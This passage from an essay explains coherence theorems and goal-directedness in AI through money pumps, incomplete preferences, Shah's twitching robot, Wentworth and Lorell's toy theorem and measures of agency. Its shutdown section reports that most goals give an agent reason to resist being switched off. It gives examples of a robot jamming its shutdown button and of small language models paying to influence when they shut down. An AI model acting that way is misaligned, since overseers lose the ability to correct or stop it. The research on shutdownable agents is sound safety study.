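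She reasons backwards from the last offer. If she reached it, she might keep the egg or pay $1 for the album, as she ranks neither above the other. Refusing the free album could therefore lead her to pay $1 for the same album, and could not get her anything she prefers to it. So if she were offered the free album, she would take it. If she were asked for $2, she would then be choosing between the egg for $2 and the free album. She doesn't rank these, so she might pay. Refusing to pay $1 at the start could thus lead her to pay $2, and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg for $1. So she pays $1 for an egg she already owned.

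The argument has ten premises. Some are mild, such as the premise that if a gap survives a small loss on one side, it also survives a small loss on the other. The most important is *Decision-Tree Separability*, the premise that the rationality of an option depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has passed up. Thornley's rule violates this. A woman who follows the rule will not pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, or pay for the album after refusing it for free. She can see that she will end up with the egg or the album at no cost, so she has no reason to pay anything. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if she were rationally bound to a tie-breaking rule of her own. He defends separability by comparing forgone options to sunk costs. The free album is gone by the last offer, and he sees no reason why having refused it should still matter.

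That may be a good objection to the rule as an account of rationality, but it is much weaker as a prediction about machines. Gustafsson wants to show that certain preferences are irrational. He says his argument against cycles isn't meant to show that cycles are likely to have bad effects, or that the situations he describes are likely to arise. A machine that remembers what it has refused escapes his money pump, whether or not it is rational. So the need to avoid exploitation doesn't by itself give a machine a reason to complete its preferences. The same problem affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for independence assumes transitivity.

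### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

An agent that can't be exploited might still do better with complete preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that it would, and that it would therefore change its preferences if it could. Wentworth had earlier defended the opposite view.

Their example is a pair of friends, David and John, who share a pizza. The friends will get a few random offers to exchange it for one with another topping, and either of them can veto an exchange. Their utilities are:

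| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Treated as one agent, the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either, just as the woman can't rank the album against A or A-minus. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom, even though both would rather have pepperoni.

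John and David could sign a contract before the offers begin. John would give up his veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David his veto on moves from anchovy to pepperoni, each with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that the two kinds of move happen equally often. Suppose that without the contract they would end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. If the contract shifts 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, the figures become 20%, 30% and 50%. David's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2.

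Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences like these are unstable, because an agent with them can always gain by completing them, at random if necessary. They present this as an intuitive argument and list several weak points. The friends ignore the future when they trade but think about it when they sign. The friends also have to agree about which offers are likely, and a topping may be worth more early on, when there is still time to exchange it.

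The gain in the example comes from replacing the pair's policy of refusing every exchange between options it can't rank. Petersen's agent chooses a plan for all the offers that might come, and it would never choose to refuse everything if another plan were better by its own preferences, so it would gain nothing from the contract. However, if an agent chooses one plan for its whole existence, it will behave like some maximiser from then on, and the gaps in its preferences will have affected only the initial choice.

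### Independence

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence in the early 1950s. Suppose a bag holds 89 white balls, 10 red and 1 black, and the colour of the one ball drawn determines the prize. People choose first between P and Q, then between R and S.

| Option | White (89) | Red (10) | Black (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
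| Q | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| R | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| S | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose P over Q because they don't want to risk a certain $1 million, and S over R because the chance of winning is low either way and S has the bigger prize. These choices violate independence. P and Q pay the same if a white ball is drawn, and so do R and S. If any other ball is drawn, P pays the same as R, and Q pays the same as S. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers P to Q to prefer R to S as well. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, $5 million has utility 1, and $1 million has utility *x*. Preferring P to Q then requires 0.11*x* to be more than 0.10, and preferring S to R requires 0.11*x* to be less than 0.10, so no value of *x* fits both choices.

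The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that such choices can be rational. In expected utility theory, each step up in utility from the worst outcome is multiplied by the probability *p* of doing at least that well. Buchak replaces *p* with a function *r*(*p*), which expresses how much weight the agent gives to outcomes it may not get. Suppose Ines gives the three prizes utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and her *r*(*p*) is *p*². P is worth 1 to her. Q is worth 0.99² × 1 for the step up to $1 million plus 0.1² × 1 for the step up to $5 million, or 0.9901. R is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and S is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. So she chooses P over Q and S over R, as many people do.

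Ines can lose money if she makes her choice in stages. Suppose a white ball wins her $1 million. If the ball isn't white, she learns only that, and then chooses between $1 million and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. She could guarantee herself $1 million by turning down the gamble. But once she knew the ball wasn't white, she would value the gamble at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million at only 1. She foresees that she would gamble, so to her the draw is equivalent to Q. If someone offers her $999,900 to skip the draw, she accepts, and ends up with $100 less than she could have guaranteed herself.

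This works only if Ines bases her second-stage decision solely on what can still happen, as Decision-Tree Separability requires. Gustafsson thinks there is a compelling money pump for independence, but only something close to one for continuity. His critics mostly reject separability. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defends *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts the best plan and carries it out, even if it would otherwise choose differently at a later stage. A resolute Ines plans to take the million, takes it, and loses nothing. She still prefers P to Q and S to R, so no utility function represents her preferences.

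The economist Mark Machina made a related point in 1989, but about what the agent prefers at the later stage. He describes a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. This violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either one. Suppose her daughter wins the toss. If only the future counted, the mother would now want to toss the coin again, and again after every later toss. Instead she gives her daughter the treat, because her son has had his chance. Machina argued that an agent who violates independence cares about risks it ran in the past, so it begs the question to assume that the agent must ignore them.

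The mother satisfies independence if "the treat after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "the treat". But if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, no choices will violate any axiom. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. This makes the money pump depend on a judgement about what it is rational to care about.

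Resolute choice is hard for people because it means doing something they no longer want to do, but a designer could build a machine that follows its plans. AI safety researchers discuss a similar policy under the name "updatelessness", and *On Money-Pump Arguments* objects to Gustafsson's whole series of arguments because updateless agents don't satisfy separability. So an agent can avoid these losses without maximising expected utility, provided it can foresee its choices and let its past affect them.

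### Agents that accept shutdown

Some researchers want to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems safer. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist being switched off, as Omohundro's chess robot does. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises Thornley's earlier theorem about this problem. The theorem has six assumptions, including transitive preferences, a weakened form of independence and planning by backward induction. Under these assumptions, an agent that can influence its own off button will act on its preferences between the resulting lotteries. Many agents would expect to achieve more by staying on, so they would try to prevent shutdown.

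Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025, last revised July 2026) proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is a history, and its length is the time until shutdown. For example, a coin-collecting robot with such preferences might prefer three coins to two among histories that end at noon, and ten coins to nine among histories that end in the evening. But it has no preference between any history that ends at noon and any that ends in the evening. This lack of preference must be a preferential gap rather than indifference, because if the robot were indifferent between all noon histories and all evening histories, transitivity would make it indifferent between two coins at noon and three.

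Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will press a robot's shutdown button at noon. The robot will have three coins if they do, and ten by evening if they don't. For one coin, it can jam the button so that it shuts down at noon only 10% of the time. A robot that maximises expected coins will jam the button, because it then gets 8.3 coins on average instead of 6.5. Thornley's robot compares only outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time. Jamming the button would leave it with two coins instead of three at noon, or nine instead of ten in the evening, so it leaves the button alone.

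*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues separately for incomplete preferences. It treats shutdown as part of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences, and each act comes with an instruction to shut down or carry on. Among other things, it requires that preferences about the task and about shutdown not depend on each other.

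Wentworth's worry about trammelling applies here too. He pictures the robot as two subagents, one concerned with histories where somebody presses the button and the other with histories where nobody does. They might agree to have the button pressed in some situations and jammed in others. Suppose thieves come in the afternoon on half of all days, leaving the robot with ten coins at noon but only two by evening. On the other days it has two at noon and ten by evening. If people press the button at random, the robot averages six coins in noon histories and six in evening ones. If it could arrange to be shut down at noon only on the days when thieves come, and on all of them, both averages would rise to ten. The robot would therefore pay for control of the button if it committed to a policy before knowing what kind of day it was, but not if it decided each morning after finding out. On any given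 day, control of the button doesn't improve either figure. Resolute choice, which protects Ines from a money pump, could therefore make this robot unsafe. Petersen agreed with Wentworth that gaps alone don't make an agent accept shutdown, and that the proposal relies on Thornley's other conditions.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a reward for training agents to satisfy POST. The agent repeats a task several times, and its reward for a given length shrinks each time it chooses that length again. It does best by varying the length at random and collecting as much as it can within each. Simple agents learned to do this in gridworlds, which are small artificial worlds made of squares.

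In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to neural networks. On tasks they had not seen in training, their agents pursued goals 11% or 18% more effectively than ordinarily trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm. Cullen and colleagues also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them in an unfamiliar setting where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. The average probability that they would do this fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training, and on 1% or fewer afterwards. This is a large improvement, but a neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown. Both models are also small by the standards of 2026, and a more capable system that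 could rewrite its own preferences might fill in the gaps in them, as Wentworth and Lorell predict.

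## If any behaviour maximises some utility function, what does the description tell us?

If a capable system filled in all the gaps in its preferences, so that a utility function represented them, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would show only that the function exists. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argued that even this is less informative than it sounds, because every way of behaving, however pointless, maximises some utility function.

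### The robot that only twitches

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and the situation can include everything that has happened so far. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy would have chosen, and 0 to every other history. A system that follows the policy always gets 1, the maximum, so it maximises expected utility.

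One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it runs for three seconds, and in each second it can either twitch or keep still, so there are eight possible histories. If a utility function assigns 1 to the history with three twitches and 0 to the other seven, the robot maximises it. We can construct a utility function in the same way for a robot that never moves, or for one that follows a long table of randomly chosen actions. The method also works when the environment is unpredictable. If a passer-by might knock the robot over, the function can assign 1 to three twitches whether or not the robot falls, so the robot is still certain to get 1.

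Shah's own version awards a point for every moment at which the system acts as the policy would, and he assumed that the system never stops running. Without that assumption, a system can sometimes score more by departing from the policy. Suppose a robot's policy is always to twitch, and someone will unplug it after three seconds unless it steps aside during the second of them, in which case it will run for ten. If it only twitches, it gets three points. If it steps aside and then goes back to twitching, it gets nine, so maximising points means stepping aside, which this robot never does. Scoring whole histories removes the problem, because after one wrong move the history is worth 0 whatever happens next.

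Unlike the robot in the example, which merely twitches, a robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to step aside, and perhaps to guard its power supply. If the robot in the example breaks down after three seconds, the utility function that fits its behaviour gives 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had pointed out a simpler case in 2000, while studying how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Shah's function, by contrast, fits the twitching robot closely, but nobody can write it down without already knowing what the robot does. Neither function helps predict what the robot would do in a fourth second. If a robot tosses a coin before each action, the two functions are equivalent, because any of the eight histories might occur and Shah's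 function gives them all the same utility of 1.

This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which is informative when the same outcomes appear in many different choices, because one number for each outcome then has to fit them all. Whole histories don't recur like this. Once the robot has twitched, every history that begins with keeping still is no longer possible, so the robot never faces the same pair of histories twice, and what it does in one second can't conflict with what it does in the next. Shah notes that if there are also no probabilities, most of the axioms have nothing to apply to. Only transitivity is left, and we can satisfy it by ranking the history that happened above the ones that didn't.

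### What follows about goals

Shah argues that every behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function, but that some behaviour, such as twitching, is not goal-directed. So being able to describe a system as an expected-utility maximiser doesn't show that it is goal-directed. The argument works for any definition of "goal-directed" that excludes at least one kind of behaviour.

Shah argues that a twitching robot could be very intelligent in one sense, so it can't be dismissed as too stupid to be relevant. Part of it might predict the future accurately and know how to bring about all sorts of results, while having no influence on what its arm does. Anyone who refuses to call this intelligence has made goals part of the definition, as Omohundro did. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but this is a fact about the people who build machines and can't be deduced from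 a theorem about preferences.

His argument does not show that advanced AI systems will lack goals, and he thought people would probably build systems that have them. He also expected a system that computes with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone has managed to write down must be fairly simple. The argument also does not make expected utility theory useless for a system we already know has a goal, since such a system still has to weigh risks in pursuing it.

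The argument does block the inference that a system is dangerous because it maximises a utility function. Shah's example is the common fear that a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function will cause a catastrophe. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and by mistake it gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst result of the mistake is a stubbed toe. The fear makes more sense if the mistake is in what a goal-directed system is trying to achieve, but then the argument for danger has to assume that the system has a goal.

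### A system that acts once, in one world

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about an agent's preferences at a single moment among outcomes, only one of which it will get. People who predict that advanced AI will look coherent are talking about what a system will do over months or years, in a world where each thing happens once. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) argued that the theorem doesn't define coherence for this case, and tried two ways of extending it.

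If outcomes are whole histories, Shah's construction applies and no behaviour is incoherent, not even that of Omohundro's driver, who circles between three cities.

Under Ngo's other definition, an outcome is a snapshot, the state of the whole world at one instant. Each snapshot has a fixed value, and a coherent agent always takes the action that leads to the highest expected total value from then on. The driver now seems incoherent, because he has spent money to get back to San Francisco, where he could have stayed for free. Yudkowsky uses a trip like this as an example of incoherence, so he can't have had whole histories in mind. But as Ngo points out, no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about snapshots rather than histories.

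The snapshot definition also excludes many ordinary goals. Suppose a woman wants to write a book that someone will read in each of the next thousand years. No snapshot can show whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Someone who wants to keep her promises, whatever the consequences, also cares about more than the final state.

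Besides, the driver never returns to exactly the same situation. When he gets back to San Francisco, he is older and remembers the trip. A utility function over complete snapshots can rank this later San Francisco above Berkeley, and Berkeley above the earlier San Francisco, so his choices fit it after all. In everyday life we ignore such differences, but no theorem requires a machine to ignore them. For example, we call a man inconsistent if he refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, although the second time he gets an ice cream together with the memory of having refused one.

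Ngo concluded that "sufficiently capable agents look coherent" is a substantive claim only if we group snapshots by the features that people consider important, and that the standard arguments don't support it in that form. He prefers to speak of goal-directedness, which explicitly depends on judgement. He later noted that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

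Gustafsson's rule counts outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. This is little help in predicting a machine, whose choices may depend on differences that it isn't rational to care about. But software is less limited than people to acting only once, because engineers can save a program and restart it from exactly the same internal state as often as they like, making it a different offer each time. The program then has no memory of the other offers, so its memories can't explain why its choices differ.

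### Behaviour in many situations

Suppose engineers find that a travel-booking program books the train when offered a train or a bus, the bus when offered a bus or a plane, and the plane when offered a plane or a train. No ranking of the three fits all these choices, but if the engineers had seen only one booking, several rankings would have fitted it. So a utility description can fail once we know what a system would do in situations other than its actual one, and Shah has accepted that the description is not vacuous in that case.

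Shah's construction already covers a system's entire policy, though, including its actions in situations that never come about. It accommodates the travel program by treating "a train when the alternative was a bus" as a different outcome from "a train when the alternative was a plane". The engineers' test can therefore refute a utility function only after someone has decided to count a train as the same outcome whatever the alternative was. That decision is reasonable for this program, because its customers want to get somewhere and don't care which options it turned down. Shah replied to the point about counterfactual behaviour by saying that his main conclusion stands, which is that coherence arguments don't imply that AI is dangerous unless one also assumes something about the world or about which utility functions are possible.

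Another reply to Shah is that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising some particular utility function, given what it believes. It is not enough that a utility function fits the system. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot perfectly. A program that simulated the world, worked out the consequences of every possible movement and picked those to which Shah's function gives 1 would be far longer and predict no better. A chess program is different, because most people would predict its moves better by asking which move is likely to win than by tracing the code by hand.

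This explains why we don't think of bottle caps as pursuing goals. But the best way to predict a system depends on who is predicting it. Shah objected that for many people without technical knowledge, the best model of a laptop is that it is trying to do something, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. A defender of the view can remove most of this dependence on the observer by comparing the lengths of the predicting programs instead of their convenience for a given person. Shah saw no conflict between the view and his own argument, since he wanted people to base their case about AI risk on goal-directedness, and the view is an account of goal-directedness.

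### A theorem about where things end up

The most precise reply restricts what the utility function may depend on. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, consider an agent that moves between states for a fixed number of steps. The current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. The agent's policy may depend on the time and the current state, but utility depends only on the final state.

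If every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal, as Ng and Russell observed. Wentworth and Lorell call this the trivial case, prove that some policies are optimal only then, and identify those policies.

Imagine a robot in a house with a kitchen, a hall and a garage. From any room it can move to either of the others or stay where it is. Only the room it ends up in matters, so only its last move matters, because until then it can still get anywhere. Here are four policies for the last move:

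| Policy | From the kitchen | From the hall | From the garage | Final values for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the garage | garage | garage | garage | any in which no room beats the garage |
| Two favourites | kitchen | kitchen | garage | kitchen and garage equal, hall no higher |
| Go round | hall | garage | kitchen | all three equal |
| Stay put | kitchen | hall | garage | all three equal |

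The robot that stays put could go from the kitchen to the hall or the garage, so if its policy is optimal, neither can be worth more than the kitchen. The same reasoning applies when it stays in the hall or the garage, so all three rooms must have the same value. The policy is therefore not optimal for any utility function that gives one final room a higher value than another, and the theorem rules it out.

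When the agent can't get everywhere in one move, earlier moves matter too, and Wentworth and Lorell find the value of each state by working backwards from the end. If *V*(*S*, *t*) is the best final value that the agent can still reach from state *S* at time *t*, then

*V*(*S*, *t*) = max *V*(*S′*, *t* + 1),

where the maximum is over the states *S′* that it can reach in one step. Suppose the three rooms are now in a row, with the hall in the middle, and their final values are 0 for the kitchen, 1 for the hall and 5 for the garage. With one move left, the kitchen is worth 1, because the robot can get only as far as the hall, while the hall and the garage are each worth 5. With two moves left, the kitchen is worth 5 as well. A robot there should go to the hall, even though ending up in the hall is worth only 1.

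The general proof relies on inconsistent choices. Suppose that at a given time the agent could move to A or B from either of two states, and it picks A from one and B from the other. If its policy is optimal, A and B must be equally valuable at that time, and so must the final states it reaches from them. Several inconsistencies can form a chain, making one final state equal in value to a second and the second equal to a third. The theorem rules out exactly those policies for which such chains connect all the final states.

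Wentworth and Lorell's theorem involves no dealer and no trades, and they use this to answer the familiar complaint that in real life nobody offers people cyclic trades. They also say that the theorem extends to approximately optimal agents. If such an agent makes inconsistent choices between two states, the values of those states may differ, but only slightly.

However, the theorem is a very lenient test of whether something is a maximiser. It rules out a policy only if the policy fits no difference in value between any two final states. The robot with two favourite rooms passes, although it is inconsistent between the kitchen and the garage, because the hall can still be worth less than either. A policy can also fail the test without being defective. A robot that stays put might be a mop that its owner carries to whichever room needs cleaning. Its behaviour makes sense, but not as an attempt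 to end up in a particular room.

### Why should only the end matter?

Suppose the mopping robot also earns 10 points for every move on which it stays put. Staying put is optimal again, even if the garage is still worth 5 at the end. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a free choice of rewards along the way can make any policy optimal. But they think people who dismiss coherence because some utility function always fits have usually misunderstood it. On their view, a system is coherent if it maximises a utility function over some specific thing, and the question of whether it does so is most substantive when that thing is far away in time. They compare this with electric fields. The right arrangement of charges can produce any field, but the possible fields are much more limited in a region with no charges.

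Their theorem also relies on describing states without recording how the agent reached them. If "in the garage after passing through the hall" and "in the garage all along" are different final states, as in the example of the driver's sunburn, no two routes ever lead to the same place. The robot then can't make inconsistent choices, and every policy is optimal for some values that are not all equal. Wentworth and Lorell's result therefore assumes both that the agent cares only about the end state and that it ignores any trace of the journey in that state. The proof also fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in, though Wentworth and Lorell expect the main lessons to carry over.

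Both assumptions might be true of some future system, but they need an argument. A commenter on the toy theorem agreed that a maximiser whose utility function comes from the restricted set may well be frightening, but asked why we should expect a superintelligence to have such a function. The commenter complained that people switch between a safe claim, that some utility function represents the system, and a much stronger one about how the system works or what it wants.

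Shah gives much the same answer to people who restrict the utility function. He grants that Yudkowsky was thinking of states of the world and not of arbitrary histories, but doubts that even states are restrictive enough unless they are described coarsely, by the features humans care about. He says the restriction comes from an intuition about what AI systems will be like, not from the mathematics. There may be good reasons for the intuition, since people might want machines that achieve results, or might train them on tasks that can't be done well without pursuing goals. But someone who has such a reason can argue from it directly to goal-directed behaviour, and the reason then supports the conclusion without help from the mathematics. The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Wentworth and Lorell report that Shah knew his construction was misleading in isolation,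 and used it because he had no better way to make a different point.

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, makes the assumption explicit by distinguishing preferences over future states from other preferences. He reads Yudkowsky's essay as being about preferences over future states. If an agent cares only about how the world will be at some later time, it should act like a maximiser of a utility function over future states, because otherwise it will do worse by its own standards. The essay doesn't show that this holds for an agent that also cares about something else, such as how it gets there.

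Suppose two office robots are asked to put a report on the manager's desk by noon. One cares only about whether the report is there at noon. The other also cares about not opening locked drawers without permission. If the figures it needs are in a locked drawer and the manager is out, the second robot may leave the desk empty. It has wasted an opportunity if we judge it only by the state of the desk at noon, but not by its own standards. Byrnes is interested in such preferences because he suspects that an agent that cares only about future states will not let people correct it or switch it off. It seems to him that being able to turn a machine off whenever we want concerns the whole course of events rather than any one state at the end.

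That doesn't make preferences over histories safe. The woman who wants her book to have a reader every year for a thousand years has a preference over histories, and a machine with the same goal would have uses for money, printing presses and influence over schools. A robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would also have uses for money and influence. One critic of Byrnes objected that preferences over histories are about what happens in the physical world, and could lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states. Whether a system seeks power depends on which histories it prefers. The earlier twitching robot is harmless because its utility function assigns 1 only to what it was going to do anyway.

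A classroom game illustrates how one might argue for the restriction. A teacher gives her pupils play money and lets them trade shares, but they all care about making the share prices spell out jokes, not about ending the lesson rich. They pass up easy profits all lesson, yet they are not failing at anything they are trying to do, and no theorem about preferences gives them a reason to change. However, if one pupil did care about money, the others would soon run out of it and that pupil would set the prices. The market would then look coherent with respect to money, because traders who lose money lose influence over prices, whatever they want.

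## How can a simple goal be told from a complicated description?

A defender of goal-directedness might reply to Shah by comparing the lengths of the programs that predict a system. This comparison leads to a test for goals. A system has a goal to the extent that naming the goal, and assuming that the system pursues it competently, lets us describe its behaviour more briefly than we otherwise could. Information theorists measure the length of a description in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

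### Counting bits

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a warehouse floor of 1,024 squares, with shelves between some of them. From any square it takes a shortest route to the packing desk, moving in one of four directions at each step. We have a map of the floor and want to describe what the robot does.

One way is to write a table with its move in every square. Picking one of four directions takes two yes-or-no answers, or bits, so the table takes 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 bits. Another way is to write a planner, a program that finds shortest routes on the map to any given square, and then name the square with the desk, which takes 10 bits because there are 1,024 squares. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the whole description takes 1,010, about half as many as the table.

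The more behaviour a goal explains, the shorter its description is relative to the table. On a floor of 64 squares, the table takes 128 bits and the goal description takes 1,006. Expanding the floor to about a million squares increases the table to about two million bits but the goal description to only 1,020. The planner can also be reused for different destinations. If the manager sends the robot to 50 different squares on the original floor, 50 tables take 102,400 bits, while one planner and 50 destinations take 1,500.

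Having a goal is a matter of degree, because a robot can pursue one imperfectly. For each square where it makes a wrong move, we can add a correction to the goal description, using 10 bits for the square and 2 for the move. With 20 corrections the description takes 1,250 bits, which is still much shorter than the table, but with 87 it is longer.

Suppose an engineer chose the robot's move in each square by tossing coins. Some utility function still fits the robot, as Shah showed, but writing it down means copying out the table of moves, and we would need a planner as well, so the goal description is no shorter than the table. A goal description is also no shorter for a robot that always tries to move north, because "always north" takes a few bits and any planner takes more.

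There are 4³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 300 moves, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no machine can store a separate response to each. Any machine that copes with such long histories must work from something much shorter than a table of responses. This doesn't show that capable systems must have goals, because the robot in the second case also follows a short rule, always heading north, without trying to get anywhere.

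### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a probability. They took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. They compare two hypotheses about a system. A *device* responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, and an *agent* pursues a goal, with some mistakes. Each hypothesis covers many possible rules or goals. In the most general version, a description of *n* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves its weight. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

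P(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d),

where *M*ₐ is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and *M*_d its probability if the system is a device.

To test this, they moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front, which allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. Their agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table converts some of their results into bits. A path takes *n* bits to encode under a hypothesis that gives it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so the hypothesis that needs fewer bits explains the path better.

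| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Round in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon, with detours | 121 | 104 |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 |

The 10-bit difference for the straight path makes an agent more than 900 times as likely as a device. The path to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was so hard to reach that getting there at all was good evidence of a goal. Neither hypothesis describes the random moves in fewer bits than a plain list, which takes 200 bits for 100 moves in four directions.

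In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Describing this path took 93 bits if the triangle was treated as a device and 133 if it was treated as an agent with a single fixed goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the agent description took only 44 bits. So whether the triangle is classed as an agent or a device can depend on which kinds of agent the observer thought to include.

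A system can count as an agent on this test without planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Part of it is a neural network that can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

If a device can be any computer program, the warehouse planner with the packing desk written into it is a device too. Describing the robot as a device then takes at most about 1,000 bits more than describing it as an agent, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as description length, which weakens this limit. But the planner with its destination is the same program whether we call it an agent or a device. It looks goal-directed because it divides into a planner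 and a goal, so we need to know whether behaviour reveals where the division lies.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare a goal with random guessing instead of with a mechanical rule. Given a utility function *U*, they predict what a system would do if it pursued *U* with some degree of reliability and was otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the predicted probability of each action is proportional to exp(*β* × its expected utility). If *β* is 0, every action is equally likely, and as *β* grows the best action becomes almost certain. The score of a policy *π* is

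MEG_U(*π*) = max_β E_π [ Σ ( log *π*_β(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *π*_β(*a* | *s*) is the predicted probability of action *a* in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of available actions. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E_π averages over what the system actually does. The score therefore measures how much better the goal predicts the system's actions than guessing does, using the level of reliability that fits best.

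Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and runs towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting *β* is about 0.69, which predicts that the mouse will run towards the cheese 80% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.72 under this prediction, and −1 under random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best *β* halves.

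When a system's goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues test a set of utility functions and take the highest score. The result depends heavily on the set. If it includes every utility function over the system's own actions, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's function fits everything. Applying the measure to a language model's text would therefore reveal little. The score can also be misleadingly low if the set leaves out what the system is actually pursuing.

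The best-fitting goal can also be narrower than the one a system was built to pursue. MacDermott and colleagues rewarded an agent on a grid for reaching any of several squares, and varied the number of squares from one to four. As the number grew, the agent's goal-directedness score for its actual reward fell, because it was easier to reach a rewarded square by accident. But its highest score across all the utility functions tested stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares and so behaved as if its goal were to reach only those.

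Intermediate steps cause a similar confusion. Suppose a clerk can affect next year's sales only through this month's catalogue. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the clerk scores at least as high on their measure for the catalogue as for the sales, if we allow every utility function over each. We can't use the measure to tell which of the two the clerk wants for its own sake.

A high score also doesn't show that a goal is simple. A warehouse robot might assign a different value to each of 1,024 squares and pursue those values perfectly. It could score as high as a robot whose only goal is to reach the desk, because the formula has no penalty for the length of the utility function. Measuring simplicity requires adding that penalty, as Orseau and colleagues do in their general version.

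### The wrong goal with the wrong planner

Both measures assume that a system's departures from its goal are random, but people's mistakes are often systematic, and a machine's might be too. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what we can infer about a person's goals without assuming anything about how well she plans, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They use "planner" for any rule, good or bad, that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a person if together they produce exactly her policy.

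Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores it. The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd pairs are always about as simple as the simplest one. For the warehouse robot, three of them are:

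- a planner that goes to the desk whatever its reward is, with a reward of 0 for everything;
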